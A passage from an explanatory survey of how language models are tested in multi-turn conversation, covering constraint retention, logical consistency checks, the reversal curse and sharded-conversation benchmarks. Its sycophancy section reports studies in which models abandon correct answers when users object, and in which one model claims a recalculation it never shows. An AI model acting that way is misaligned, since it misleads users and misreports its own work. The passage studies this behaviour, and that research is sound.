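The question "What is the capital of Australia?" contains no constraint, so k is zero in ComplexIF's formula. By convention, a product with no factors equals 1, so every reply passes, including the wrong answer "Sydney". The question therefore can't be used to detect any of the failures in this section.

A quick test can reveal some of them if it includes a constraint. In *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Myung (2026) first tells the model to answer in at most five sentences from now on. After several messages on other topics, the user asks for something that invites a long answer, such as an account of the entire rise and fall of the Byzantine Empire. For comparison, Myung also put the rule and a similar question together in one message. The table shows the percentage of replies that stayed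 within five sentences.

| Model | One message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 89 |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 63 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92 | 54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93 | 24 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, both older models, tied when the rule and the question came in the same message, but their scores were 26 points apart in conversation. Accuracy did not fall steadily as conversations grew from 5 to 11 turns, so a tester may not need a long one.

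The result also depends on the task. In Myung's tests, GPT-4o chose the right tool for each request in a mixed conversation 99% of the time, but it extracted the correct final details of a restaurant booking after changes and distractions 86% of the time. The answer key for such a task also needs checking. In one published example, the user books a table for 7 pm and mentions that a friend booked for 6 pm, but the key gives 6 pm as the correct time, so the model's answer of 7 pm counts as an error.

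Anyone can try the five-sentence test in a few minutes and grade it by counting, without knowing anything about Byzantium. But one attempt is weak evidence, since GPT-4o would pass 63% of the time. The chance of passing in all of three separate conversations would be about 25% for GPT-4o and 70% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

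## Tests of logical consistency and conversational coherence

A tester can check instruction following by adding a constraint to a single factual question, but testing logical consistency requires at least two answers to compare. Although a long reply can contradict itself, a one-word answer such as "Canberra" can only conflict with another of the model's answers.

### Consistency checks and their chance levels

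A consistency check is a set of questions in which each answer limits what the others can consistently be. The table lists six kinds of check and the share of each kind that a model would pass by answering at random.

| Check | Example of what it requires | Random answers pass |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The same answer to "Is Canberra Australia's capital?" and "Is the capital of Australia Canberra?" | 50% |
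| Negation | Opposite answers to "Is it true that Canberra is the capital?" and "Is it false that Canberra is the capital?" | 50% |
| Implication | "Yes" to "Is Rex a mammal?" after "yes" to "Is Rex a dog?" | 75% |
| Transitivity | "Yes" to "Are all poodles mammals?" after "yes" to "Are all poodles dogs?" and "Are all dogs mammals?" | 87.5% |
| Ordering | No circle when the model picks the older person in each pair from Ann, Ben and Cleo | 75% |
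| Reversal | Naming Tom Cruise as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son after naming her as his mother | Almost never |

Two random yes/no answers have four equally likely combinations. The negation check allows two of them, and the implication check rules out only "yes" followed by "no". Three answers have eight combinations. The transitivity check rules out one, "yes, yes, no", and the ordering check rules out two, because the answers can form a cycle in either direction.

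A pass rate therefore needs the same correction for guessing as a multiple-choice score. Random answers avoid circles 75% of the time, so a model that avoids them 80% of the time has covered only a fifth of the distance from random answers to perfect ones. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) apply the same correction in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*.

The correction doesn't protect against a model giving the same answer to every question. A model that always answers "no" fails every negation check in the table but passes all the paraphrase, implication and transitivity checks, so a tester who used only implication checks would rate it as perfectly logical.

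### Consistent but wrong

The clearest example of consistency without truth comes from an early study of paraphrase, *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021). It collected 328 ways of expressing 38 relations, such as "Homeland premiered on ..." and "Homeland originally aired on ...". A model had to fill the blank from a list of candidates. BERT-large, a model that predates ChatGPT, gave the same answer to 61% of the pairs of phrasings. It got 48% of the facts right in the standard wording, but only 30% right in every wording.

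For comparison, they included a simple rule that always gives the most common answer for each relation. It was 100% consistent and 23% accurate.

Consistency was still some evidence of knowledge. On facts that BERT-large got right in at least one wording, its answers agreed across wordings 65% of the time, compared with 48% on facts it never got right. SimpleQA similarly found that when a model was asked the same question repeatedly, the answers it gave most often were the most likely to be right.

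An inconsistency between a model's answers shows that at least one of them is wrong, even when nobody knows the right answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for such inconsistencies in forecasts of future events. They asked GPT-4 for the probability that something would happen and, separately, for the probability that it would not. The two should add up to 100%, but in 11% of 175 pairs the total was off by more than 20 percentage points.

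GPT-4 had a much higher rate of strong violations on a check based on Bayes' rule, at 59% of 51 sets of questions, but the two rates are not comparable. The check compares two ways of calculating the probability that both of two events happen. Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the difference before applying their threshold of 0.2, so a difference of just over four percentage points counted as a strong violation.

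A model can also give inconsistent answers by chance. To measure this, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 and an older model the same questions four times, and found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations on their paraphrase check. A tester who gets only one answer to each of two wordings may mistake random variation for an effect of the wording.

A model that does well on one check may not do well on others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together, violations of the negation check fell from 11% to 3%. Violations of the paraphrase check rose from about 13% to 17%, but that is only five questions and could be chance.

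### Same accuracy, different consistency

Newer models can score the same on plain questions but differ widely when the questions are reformulated. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 short logic questions and four new versions of each. One question says that the ground is wet if it is raining, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. One version replaces the rule with its logically equivalent contrapositive, that if the ground is not wet, it is not raining. The others add a double negation, ask the opposite question or change only the grammar. The table gives the percentage of questions each model got right.

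| Model | Original question | All five versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, thinking | 96.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 92.9 | 86.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 |

With thinking off, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini had identical scores on the original questions but were 26 points apart on the full sets. Adding more original questions would not have revealed this difference. The older o4-mini, which always reasons before it answers, scored slightly below both on the original questions but well above both on the full sets.

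Gu and Chen call the second score consistency, but it also requires every answer to be right, so a model that gave five consistent but wrong answers would fail. This requirement makes little difference for GPT-5.4-mini, because it got almost all the original questions right, so nearly every later error contradicted an earlier answer.

The model made most of its errors on two kinds of rewording. It kept the right answer 85% of the time with a double negation and 72% with the contrapositive, compared with 99% when only the grammar changed.

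Some of these failures may come from confusing wording more than poor logic. Most people would have to pause before answering "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" Even "Is the ground not wet?" is awkward, because "no" can mean either that the ground is wet or that it isn't. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with overall scores above 90% generally handled negation well, although GPT-4o fell to chance or below on three patterns of inference.

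Thinking helped GPT-5.4 with stacked negations but hurt it on questions about "all" and "some", where the share of fully correct sets fell from 92% to 20%. It answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of those 250 questions, and all 119 answers were wrong according to the answer key. The correct answer to such questions can depend on whether "all" is taken to imply that at least one example exists. In modern formal logic it isn't, so "all unicorns are white" is true if there are no unicorns, and it does not follow that some unicorn is white. If any of the questions require inferring "some" from "all" in this way, "Cannot be determined" is a defensible answer to them.

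Richardson and colleagues looked for consistency in a model's probabilities instead of its answers. They studied models of up to 14 billion parameters, before the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. In roughly four cases out of five, the models' probabilities made a sentence and its negation both plausible or both implausible, which is worse than random verdicts would do.

Larger models did worse on implication. The smallest Gemma 3 model passed 80% of the checks and the largest passed 45%. This is mainly because larger models give more probability to a specific completion, such as "A golden retriever is a dog", than to a broader one, such as "A golden retriever is a mammal". That may only reflect how people write, since few would describe a golden retriever as a mammal. Richardson and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

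### Facts in reverse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When a question followed the order of the training sentence, the largest model was right 97% of the time if the answer was a name and 50% of the time if it was a description. The model was almost never right when the question reversed that order.

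They also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. Given a parent it had named, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. The training data probably mention a celebrity such as Tom Cruise far more often than his mother, so the first question is easier for the model.

Most of these failures are not strictly contradictions. A model that names Tom Cruise's mother but doesn't know who her son is has not made inconsistent claims. It would contradict itself only if it named someone else as her only son. The failures also don't show that the model cannot reverse a statement, since Berglund and colleagues note that models do this easily when the original sentence is in the conversation. The difficulty is in recalling the fact when asked about the mother instead of the son.

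A tester also has to choose the reversed question carefully. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a sentence does not always produce a statement that follows from the original. For example, "Canberra is a city" does not imply that a city is Canberra. The relation "parent of" does have a proper inverse, "child of".

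Newer models have a much smaller gap between recalling facts in their original direction and in reverse. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model could supply each fact when given the preceding text from the article. With thinking off, GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it could supply this way in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Thinking reduced the gap from nine points to two. In a multiple-choice format, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could recognise answers that they could not produce.

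Getting both directions right does not prove that a model has one piece of knowledge that works both ways. Some training methods reduce the reversal problem, but *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) finds signs that the resulting models store the two directions separately.

Calderon and colleagues also reworded their questions and found no significant effect in 104 statistical comparisons. This is a great improvement on the models of 2021, but the comparisons concern overall performance. Meincke and colleagues' results showed that overall performance can stay steady even when rewording a question changes individual answers.

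### When the user objects

The question "Are you sure?" contains no new information, so it gives a model no reason to abandon a right answer. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues tested this question and four other challenges in *Are You Sure?* (2023), using ten models and seven tasks with fixed answer options. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

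The wording of the challenge made a large difference. "Are you sure?" alone changed 27% of answers, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" changed 57%. The 46% that *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) attributes to a simple "are you sure?" is the average over all five challenges.

A changed answer can also be an improvement. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, and all ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones. Accuracy still fell because the models usually started with more right answers than wrong ones, and a model may replace one wrong answer with another.

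Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a formula for the balance. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, k the share of right answers that the model abandons and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The change in accuracy is

(1 − a)c − ak

Challenging a model's answers raises its accuracy if a, its initial accuracy, is below c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. Lee applied this to four small open-weight models with their thinking mode off, using the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of them, Qwen3-4B, initially got 66% of answers right. When replies to the challenge were limited to 96 tokens, it abandoned 8% of its right answers and corrected 12% of its wrong ones, so accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 14% and corrected 43%, and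 accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Laban and colleagues had limited replies to 200 tokens, which may have made their models look worse at correcting themselves.

*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a less favourable result for short factual answers, where empty challenges turned right answers wrong but did not correct wrong ones. The type of question may explain the difference. More room to write lets a model redo a calculation or compare four listed options, but may not help it recall a name.

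With a famous capital, a is close to 100%, so a challenge has almost nothing to correct and can do little but harm. Objecting to "Canberra" tests only whether the model keeps a correct answer, and a model that never reconsiders anything would pass. The tester also needs to challenge a wrong answer, which requires a harder question.

A model's tone doesn't reliably show whether it will change its answer. Lee found that OLMo-2 7B, another of the small models, opened 80% of its replies to the challenge with a concession such as "You're right" but abandoned only 20% of its right answers. High confidence doesn't always prevent a model from abandoning a right answer, either. Qwen3-4B abandoned 11% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%.

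Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran a much larger experiment on sycophancy, which here means giving way to users to please them. They tested eleven commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Because a model may change its answer even when nobody objects, they ran a copy of each conversation without the objection. On longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer without an objection up to 26% of the time.

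One study used 240 moral questions to compare how models responded when a user stated the opposite opinion and when a user merely disputed the answer. Across ten of the models, the rankings for resistance to the two kinds of objection were almost unrelated. A stated opinion raised the rate of changed verdicts by 38 points for GPT-5 mini and 13 for Claude Haiku 4.5, while a mild dispute raised it by 5 points for GPT-5 mini and 22 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A tester who tries only one kind of objection could easily pick the model that is worse at resisting the other.

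The arithmetic problems had known answers, so Huang and Zhang could check whether a model's new answer was better than its old one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its working in 15% of replies when nobody objected, and in 70% to 91% after most of the polite objections. Of the replies with working, 85% to 94% ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answers without showing any working, and a stated opinion made it abandon right answers more often than wrong ones. In one conversation, it announced a recalculation but showed no working and gave a new, wrong number.

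### Rating a whole conversation

Objecting to a model's last answer tests whether the model will contradict it. To stay coherent, a model must also keep track of what the user has said, which version of a plan is current and what a word like "it" refers to. *MT-Eval* (Kwan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested several of these abilities in 168 conversations with 1,170 user turns. A program scored the tasks that required a model to remember something from the start of the conversation. GPT-4 rated most of the other replies, including its own, from 1 to 10, and came first among the 11 models.

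Kwan and colleagues also rewrote most of the turns as self-contained messages. Llama-2-chat-13B scored 7.6 on these and Vicuna-13B scored 7.1. In conversation, their scores fell to 5.5 and 6.5, which put Vicuna-13B ahead.

To find out why, Kwan and colleagues examined 200 replies by five models, choosing those whose ratings had dropped most in conversation. In 99, the model had ignored an earlier instruction, and in 96, errors earlier in the conversation had caused the poor reply. The remaining five were grading mistakes. The 96 replies show that coherence, like logical consistency, does not guarantee correctness, because a reply can fit the conversation by building on an earlier mistake.

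Ratings of style can miss such errors entirely. In *BotChat* (Duan, Wei and colleagues, 2024), language models wrote whole conversations and also judged them, with GPT-4 in both roles. GPT-4's conversations were indistinguishable from human ones in style and flow, while other models tended to be long-winded. Neither result shows whether turn 15 of a conversation was consistent with turn 2.

*Hy-MultiTurn*, the Chinese benchmark from 2026, labels specific errors instead. Its designers worked out the right answer to each task from the conversation and fixed the marking scheme before adding irrelevant turns. In one task, a user mentions cat hair on the couch and, more than 40 turns later, asks for ten easy flowers for the home. Lilies are poisonous to cats, so a reply that recommends them scores zero, however good the rest is. Other tasks check whether the model uses a price the user has since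 changed, or takes "it" to mean the most recent topic instead of the intended one.

The marking scheme has 6,317 items, which allows two scores. GPT-5.5 earned 77% of the available marks, but only 41% of its replies were right in every detail. A user may well find one of its replies sensible and miss an outdated figure that makes it unusable.

The errors also have different causes. Grok 4.5's reply took account of the cat and the danger of lilies, but recommended other flowers that are poisonous to cats. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% on working out what a word referred to but 54% on tracking changing values, because its earlier replies still contained the old values. In a side experiment, removing the models' earlier replies from the conversation reduced these errors. However, keeping those replies helped models recall details that the user had mentioned in passing.

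For five of the six kinds of task, three judge models from different companies decide whether a reply satisfies each item. Any two judges agreed on 94% of decisions. Judges can agree by chance, particularly if most items receive the same verdict. *Hy-MultiTurn* therefore reports Fleiss' kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement in the same way as the correction for guessing. The kappa of 0.835 implies that chance alone would produce about 64% agreement.

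Models can agree closely and still be wrong because they may share the same blind spots, so comparing their judgments with people's gives better evidence. In MultiChallenge, judge models agreed with human raters far more often when a person had written a specific question for each conversation. Simply asking a chatbot whether a long conversation was coherent does not give it such a question.

### A valid argument and a right conclusion

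Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. This is a different sense of the word from the validity of a test. Here are three arguments for the true conclusion that Canberra is in the southern hemisphere:

- Every Australian city is in the southern hemisphere, and Canberra is an Australian city.
- Every capital is in the southern hemisphere, and Canberra is a capital.
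- Some capitals are in the southern hemisphere, and Canberra is a capital.

The first argument is valid and has true premises. The second is also valid, but its first premise is false. The third has true premises but is invalid, because Canberra might not have been one of those capitals. If a model only answers "yes" when asked whether Canberra is in the southern hemisphere, a tester can't tell which of these arguments it used, if any.

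Asking for reasons helps, as it did in the car wash experiment, where some models chose "drive" for irrelevant reasons. But written reasoning can be persuasive without being sound. Huang and Zhang inserted step-by-step calculations into the conversation as if Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written them. A correct calculation made the model less likely to abandon a right answer after an objection, although this effect was no longer clear on a new set of problems. A calculation with one altered step also made the model less likely to abandon the resulting wrong answer, at least when the user merely disputed it.

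The written steps may also not have produced the answer, since even meaningless filler raised a model's accuracy when Gekhman and colleagues used it in place of thinking.

A better method is to choose premises that lead away from the familiar fact. For example, a tester can ask the model to suppose that every capital is its country's largest city and that Canberra is Australia's capital, and then ask which city would be Australia's largest. A model that follows the argument will answer "Canberra" instead of recalling the real answer, "Sydney". But a model could also say "Canberra" just because it is the only city in the question. The tester can check for this by changing "every capital" to "some capitals" in a new conversation. The premises then no longer imply "Canberra", so the model should answer "Sydney".

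## Experiments that give the same task in one message and in a conversation

A low score in a long conversation may only mean that the task was hard. To isolate the effect of the conversation, researchers can give a model the same task in a single message and spread over several turns, keeping the information, the right answer and the scoring rule the same. A model that lacks the necessary knowledge or skill should fail both versions. If a model succeeds with one message but fails in conversation, a lack of knowledge or skill doesn't explain the failure.

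This kind of experiment needs a task with several details that all affect the answer, so that the user can hold some of them back until later. "What is the capital of Australia?" is too short to split up this way.

### One snowball problem, three versions

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. ICLR (2026), a leading machine learning conference, named the paper one of its outstanding papers. One of the tasks is a school maths problem about how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Since 8 melt in an hour, he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

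Each task came in three versions:

- The full version is the original problem in one message.
- The concatenated version splits the problem into short pieces, called shards, and lists them as bullet points in one message.
- The sharded conversation reveals the shards over several turns, at most one per turn.

In the sharded conversation, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages might add that he is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and finally that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers just before the last message will probably say 3 hours and then have to correct itself.

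The concatenated version, which lists the pieces of the split problem in one message, is a control. Splitting a problem changes its wording and could lose information, but either of these should also make the model do worse with the list. If the model does well with the list and badly in conversation, the new wording did not cause the poor result.

GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It picks the shard that best fits the conversation so far and rephrases it. The model under test isn't told that more details will follow. Whenever it proposes a complete answer, the software scores it, and the conversation ends when an answer is right or the user has no shards left. On tasks with right and wrong answers, the model can therefore make several attempts in a conversation but only one in a single message, which should favour the conversation.

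### A drop of 39%

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on about 600 instructions from six kinds of task, running each version ten times. On every kind of task, every model did worse in sharded conversations than with the full version. The table gives the average scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of the time, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
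|---|---|---|---|
| Python function | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database query | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Commands for other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Maths problem | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Caption for a table | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summary of documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

The average drop across all models and tasks was 39%. This averages relative drops, so a fall from 90 to 45 and a fall from 30 to 15 both count as 50%. The paper also gives other numbers for the same experiment. Its introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, and its first figure gives 35%.

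Scores on the concatenated version averaged 95.1% of those on the full version. They were this close partly because Laban and colleagues had discarded any instruction whose concatenated version scored below 80% of the full version's score. But this filter can't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98% of the software commands right from a list and 36% in conversation.

Strong models lost about as large a share of their scores as weak ones. The two reasoning models in the experiment, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others at avoiding the drop.

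Spreading a task over several turns does not always lower performance. In an additional experiment, the user asked for ten German sentences to be translated into English and supplied them two at a time. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did no worse than when they received all ten at once. A model can translate each pair as it arrives, whereas learning that snowballs are melting changes the whole answer.

### Aptitude and unreliability

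An average can't show whether a model always fails the same tasks or fails each task now and then. Laban and colleagues therefore calculated three figures for each instruction from its ten runs:

- The average is the mean of the ten scores.
- Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the scores, which shows how well the model does in its best runs.
- Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, which is the gap between its best and worst runs.

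Suppose a model given the full version of each task solves the same nine of ten tasks in every run. Its average is 90%, its aptitude is 90 and its unreliability is 0. In conversation, its average falls to 60%. If it solves the same six tasks in every run, its aptitude has fallen to 60 and its unreliability is still 0. If it instead solves each of the original nine tasks in about two runs out of three, its aptitude is still 90 but its unreliability has risen to 90.

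The results were closer to the second case. On average, aptitude was 16% lower and unreliability 112% higher in the sharded conversation than in the full version. The best and worst runs of the same sharded task differed by about 50 points. More capable models were also more reliable with single messages, but all the models were about equally unreliable in conversation.

Some of this contrast comes from how the measures are defined. On a pass/fail task with ten runs, the usual way of calculating percentiles gives a model an aptitude of 100 even if it succeeds only twice. If a model drops from ten successes to two, its aptitude stays at 100 and the whole decline counts as unreliability. "Aptitude" here means that a model can sometimes do the task, but most users want it to succeed more consistently.

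Such variation makes the problem hard to spot with a quick comparison. GPT-4.1 solved 92% of the maths problems when given the full version in one message and 71% in conversation. If the results were independent, a tester who tried one problem both ways would see the model succeed with one message and fail in conversation only 27% of the time (0.917 × 0.293), and would see no sign of harm from the conversation the other 73% of the time.

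Lowering the temperature reduced unreliability much less in sharded conversations than with single messages. For GPT-4o, a temperature of zero cut unreliability from about 18 points to 3 with the full version. In sharded conversations, unreliability was still about 30 points with both the model and the simulated user at zero. One different word in an early reply can change the rest of a conversation.

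### Are simulated users too artificial?

Few people ask for help one detail at a time, and a language model playing a user may not behave like a person. Laban and colleagues accept that their conversations are unrealistic but argue that real ones are probably harder. Their simulated user never changes the goal, misunderstands a term or gives up, and always supplies every necessary detail by the end.

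They also checked whether shard size mattered. They split each of 31 instructions into anything from two to eight shards, then tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Both models became much less reliable with only two shards, and further splitting made little difference, so the drop doesn't depend on a user giving out information in tiny pieces. Mistakes by the simulator aren't the main cause either. In 200 conversations the researchers inspected, such mistakes put the model under test at a disadvantage less than 2% of the time.

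Comparisons with real people partly support the claim that simulated users are easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on customer service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, and models succeeded more often with them than with people. But *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made models look better on moderately difficult retail tasks and worse on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user shifted success rates by up to 9 percentage points. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulators can be an effective and cheap substitute for people.

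The 39% drop is good evidence that delivery alone can cause failures, but it doesn't measure how much worse chatbots perform in everyday conversations, because that also depends on how often real conversations resemble sharded ones. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found that 36% of users' later messages in real chats could be answered without any of the earlier conversation. However, Laban and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had to put complete benchmark questions to a chatbot, and typed in all the details only 34% of the time.

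### Results from newer models

The 15 models date from 2025 or earlier. In September 2026, Li, Li and colleagues reported results in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* for five models, two of them much newer, on the same six kinds of task. They scored only the final reply, so a correct answer earlier in the conversation did not count. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference in score between the full version and the sharded conversation was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B.

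These differences are absolute, so they are not comparable with the 39% relative drop. GPT-4o was tested in both experiments, and its score fell by about 0.28 in absolute terms in the earlier one, so the set-up also affects the size of the drop. In the newer experiment, scores fell less for GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 than for the older GPT-4o, but neither drop was close to zero.

Grok 4.5 had the highest score with the full version, while GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest drop. Li and colleagues conclude that doing well with one message does not imply doing well in conversation. Five models are too few to establish how closely the two are related, and a model with a higher starting score can drop further.

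A larger experiment from the same month supports the same conclusion but also shows why the concatenated control is necessary. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) used 750 factual questions that require several linked facts. For example, the user mentions that a show "was created by whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire", a cartoon character, but doesn't ask who voices him. The paper scores answers with F1, which gives partial credit for words that match the reference answer.

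Ten models answering from memory averaged 0.230 with the full question and 0.190 in conversation, a relative fall of 17%. They scored about 0.205 with the concatenated version, which gives the reworded question in one message. On a 100-point scale, then, about 2.5 of the 4.0 points lost came from rewording the question and about 1.5 from spreading it over several turns. The loss from spreading it out may be larger than that, because Handa and Azad scored each conversation by the model's best answer.

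When the models could also retrieve documents, unreliability rose by 47% from the full question to the conversation, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points. Llama-3.3-70B scored 5.1 points higher than Gemma-4-31B with full questions, but the two were level in conversation, where Gemma lost just 0.7 points. Testing them only with full questions would therefore have shown a gap that a user who asked in stages would not have noticed.

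In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models tasks either directly or through a conversation in which the user revised or withdrew earlier requests. The final task was the same in both cases, but the models produced significantly fewer fully correct solutions after the conversation.

### How a model's earlier replies affect later ones

Laban and colleagues noticed that models often answer before they have enough information, fill the gaps with assumptions and then fail to discard them. On the programming and maths tasks, the average score was 31 when the model first proposed an answer in the first fifth of the conversation's turns, and 64 when it waited until the last fifth.

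This comparison may exaggerate how much answering early hurts performance. A conversation ends as soon as an answer is right, so if timing is measured relative to the conversation's actual length, a correct first attempt always counts as late. Program length also suggests a problem, and it does not depend on timing. Even correct Python programs were 27% longer when they came from sharded conversations than when they came from full instructions, probably because they still contained parts of earlier attempts.

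In another test, the user ended the conversation with a message that repeated everything said so far. GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose from 59% to 77%, but it scored 91% when it received the shards as a list with no conversation before them. The last message contained all the necessary information, so something in the earlier turns was still lowering the score.

One possible cause is the model's own earlier replies, since any mistakes in them stay in the input. Huang and colleagues describe a real chat in which a user asked for code that used one method of analysing data and later asked for a different method. The model kept a setting that suited only the first method, which caused a bug. It wrote correct code when the earlier reply was left out of its input.

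Huang and colleagues used a judge model to check 729 GPT-5.2 replies for such carry-over and found it in 14%. They then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated the flagged replies again. Every case in the three most common categories disappeared. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can't carry over an error from a reply that is no longer there. In a more useful comparison of overall quality, replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better results than keeping it in full, while removing the earlier replies made new ones slightly worse. On sharded maths problems, however, removing the earlier replies recovered part of the lost accuracy.

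Li and colleagues did this on a larger scale. They replayed 2,973 sharded conversations with the same user messages, but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, which is about a seventh of the average gap between scores for one message and for a conversation. The effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 0.22 on commands for other software but fell by 0.13 on programming, where an earlier draft may be worth keeping. On tasks with right and wrong answers, the change turned 51% of the failures into successes and 15% of the successes into failures.

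In a smaller set of conversations, repeating "Acknowledged" until it had as many words as the original reply gave almost the same improvement as using it once, so shorter input was not the reason for the improvement.

Replacing a single earlier reply sometimes let a model complete a task it had failed. Li and colleagues selected 157 conversations in which a model had failed a pass/fail task that it could do from one message. They replaced one earlier reply at a time and let the model continue from there. In 76 of the conversations (48%), the model succeeded after at least one of these replacements. Some would have succeeded on a second try anyway, especially since most conversations had several replies to replace, and each replacement gave the model another try. To account for this, the researchers reran 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, both with and without a replaced reply. Replacing a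 reply still raised the score by 0.085 on average.

This may be why ComplexIF, in which strong models wrote the earlier replies, found no effect of length. But the results leave most of the gap unexplained. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the gap to a misunderstanding between user and model, and reports that performance improves considerably when another component rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions. But Zhang and colleagues found that models given a correct statement of what the user finally wanted still did worse than they did with a single message. Misunderstanding the user can therefore explain only part of the gap in their experiment.

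### When the earlier turns are unnecessary

In a sharded conversation, a model has to combine details from several messages. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tested an easier situation, in which the last message contains everything the model needs. The earlier turns are about related topics, and the model could ignore them.

The benchmark takes instructions from an existing test of single replies and puts up to seven other requests before each one. An older version of GPT-4 supplies the assistant's earlier replies, so every model continues from the same conversation. GPT-4.1 then compares two replies by the same model, one written at the end of the conversation and one in response to the last message alone. A win rate of 50% means that the conversation made no difference overall. Because both replies come from the same model, a lack of knowledge should affect them equally.

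Graf and colleagues also compared each model's replies in conversation with GPT-4's replies to the single messages, which measures overall quality.

| Model | Win rate against itself | Win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53.2 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 48.5 | 67.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0 | 82.5 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 40.2 | 83.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 34.0 | 52.4 |

GPT-5 Chat wrote the best replies in conversation, but they were noticeably worse than its replies to single messages. The much weaker Qwen3 8B did slightly better with a conversation than without one. Someone choosing a chatbot should still prefer GPT-5 Chat, because its overall quality is so much higher. Comparing a model's replies with and without a conversation is useful for finding out whether its developer has neglected conversation.

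The win rates measure how often a judge model preferred a reply, not how many replies contained errors. The comparison with GPT-4 corrects for reply length, but the main score for the self-comparison does not. If a model writes shorter replies in conversation and the judge prefers long ones, length accounts for part of the model's apparent decline.

### Training that a knowledge test would miss

Graf and colleagues then trained a small model, Olmo 3 7B, on artificial conversations. In one experiment they used preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. In the other they used supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example replies. They measured the effect on conversation, on instruction following in single messages (IFEval) and on knowledge (MMLU, the multiple-choice exam).

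| Training | Win rate against itself | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference tuning, no added conversations | 35.0 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| With 20,000 added conversations | 44.2 | 82.8 | 68.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, original | 30.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| With 10,000 added conversations | 42.9 | 76.7 | 61.4 |

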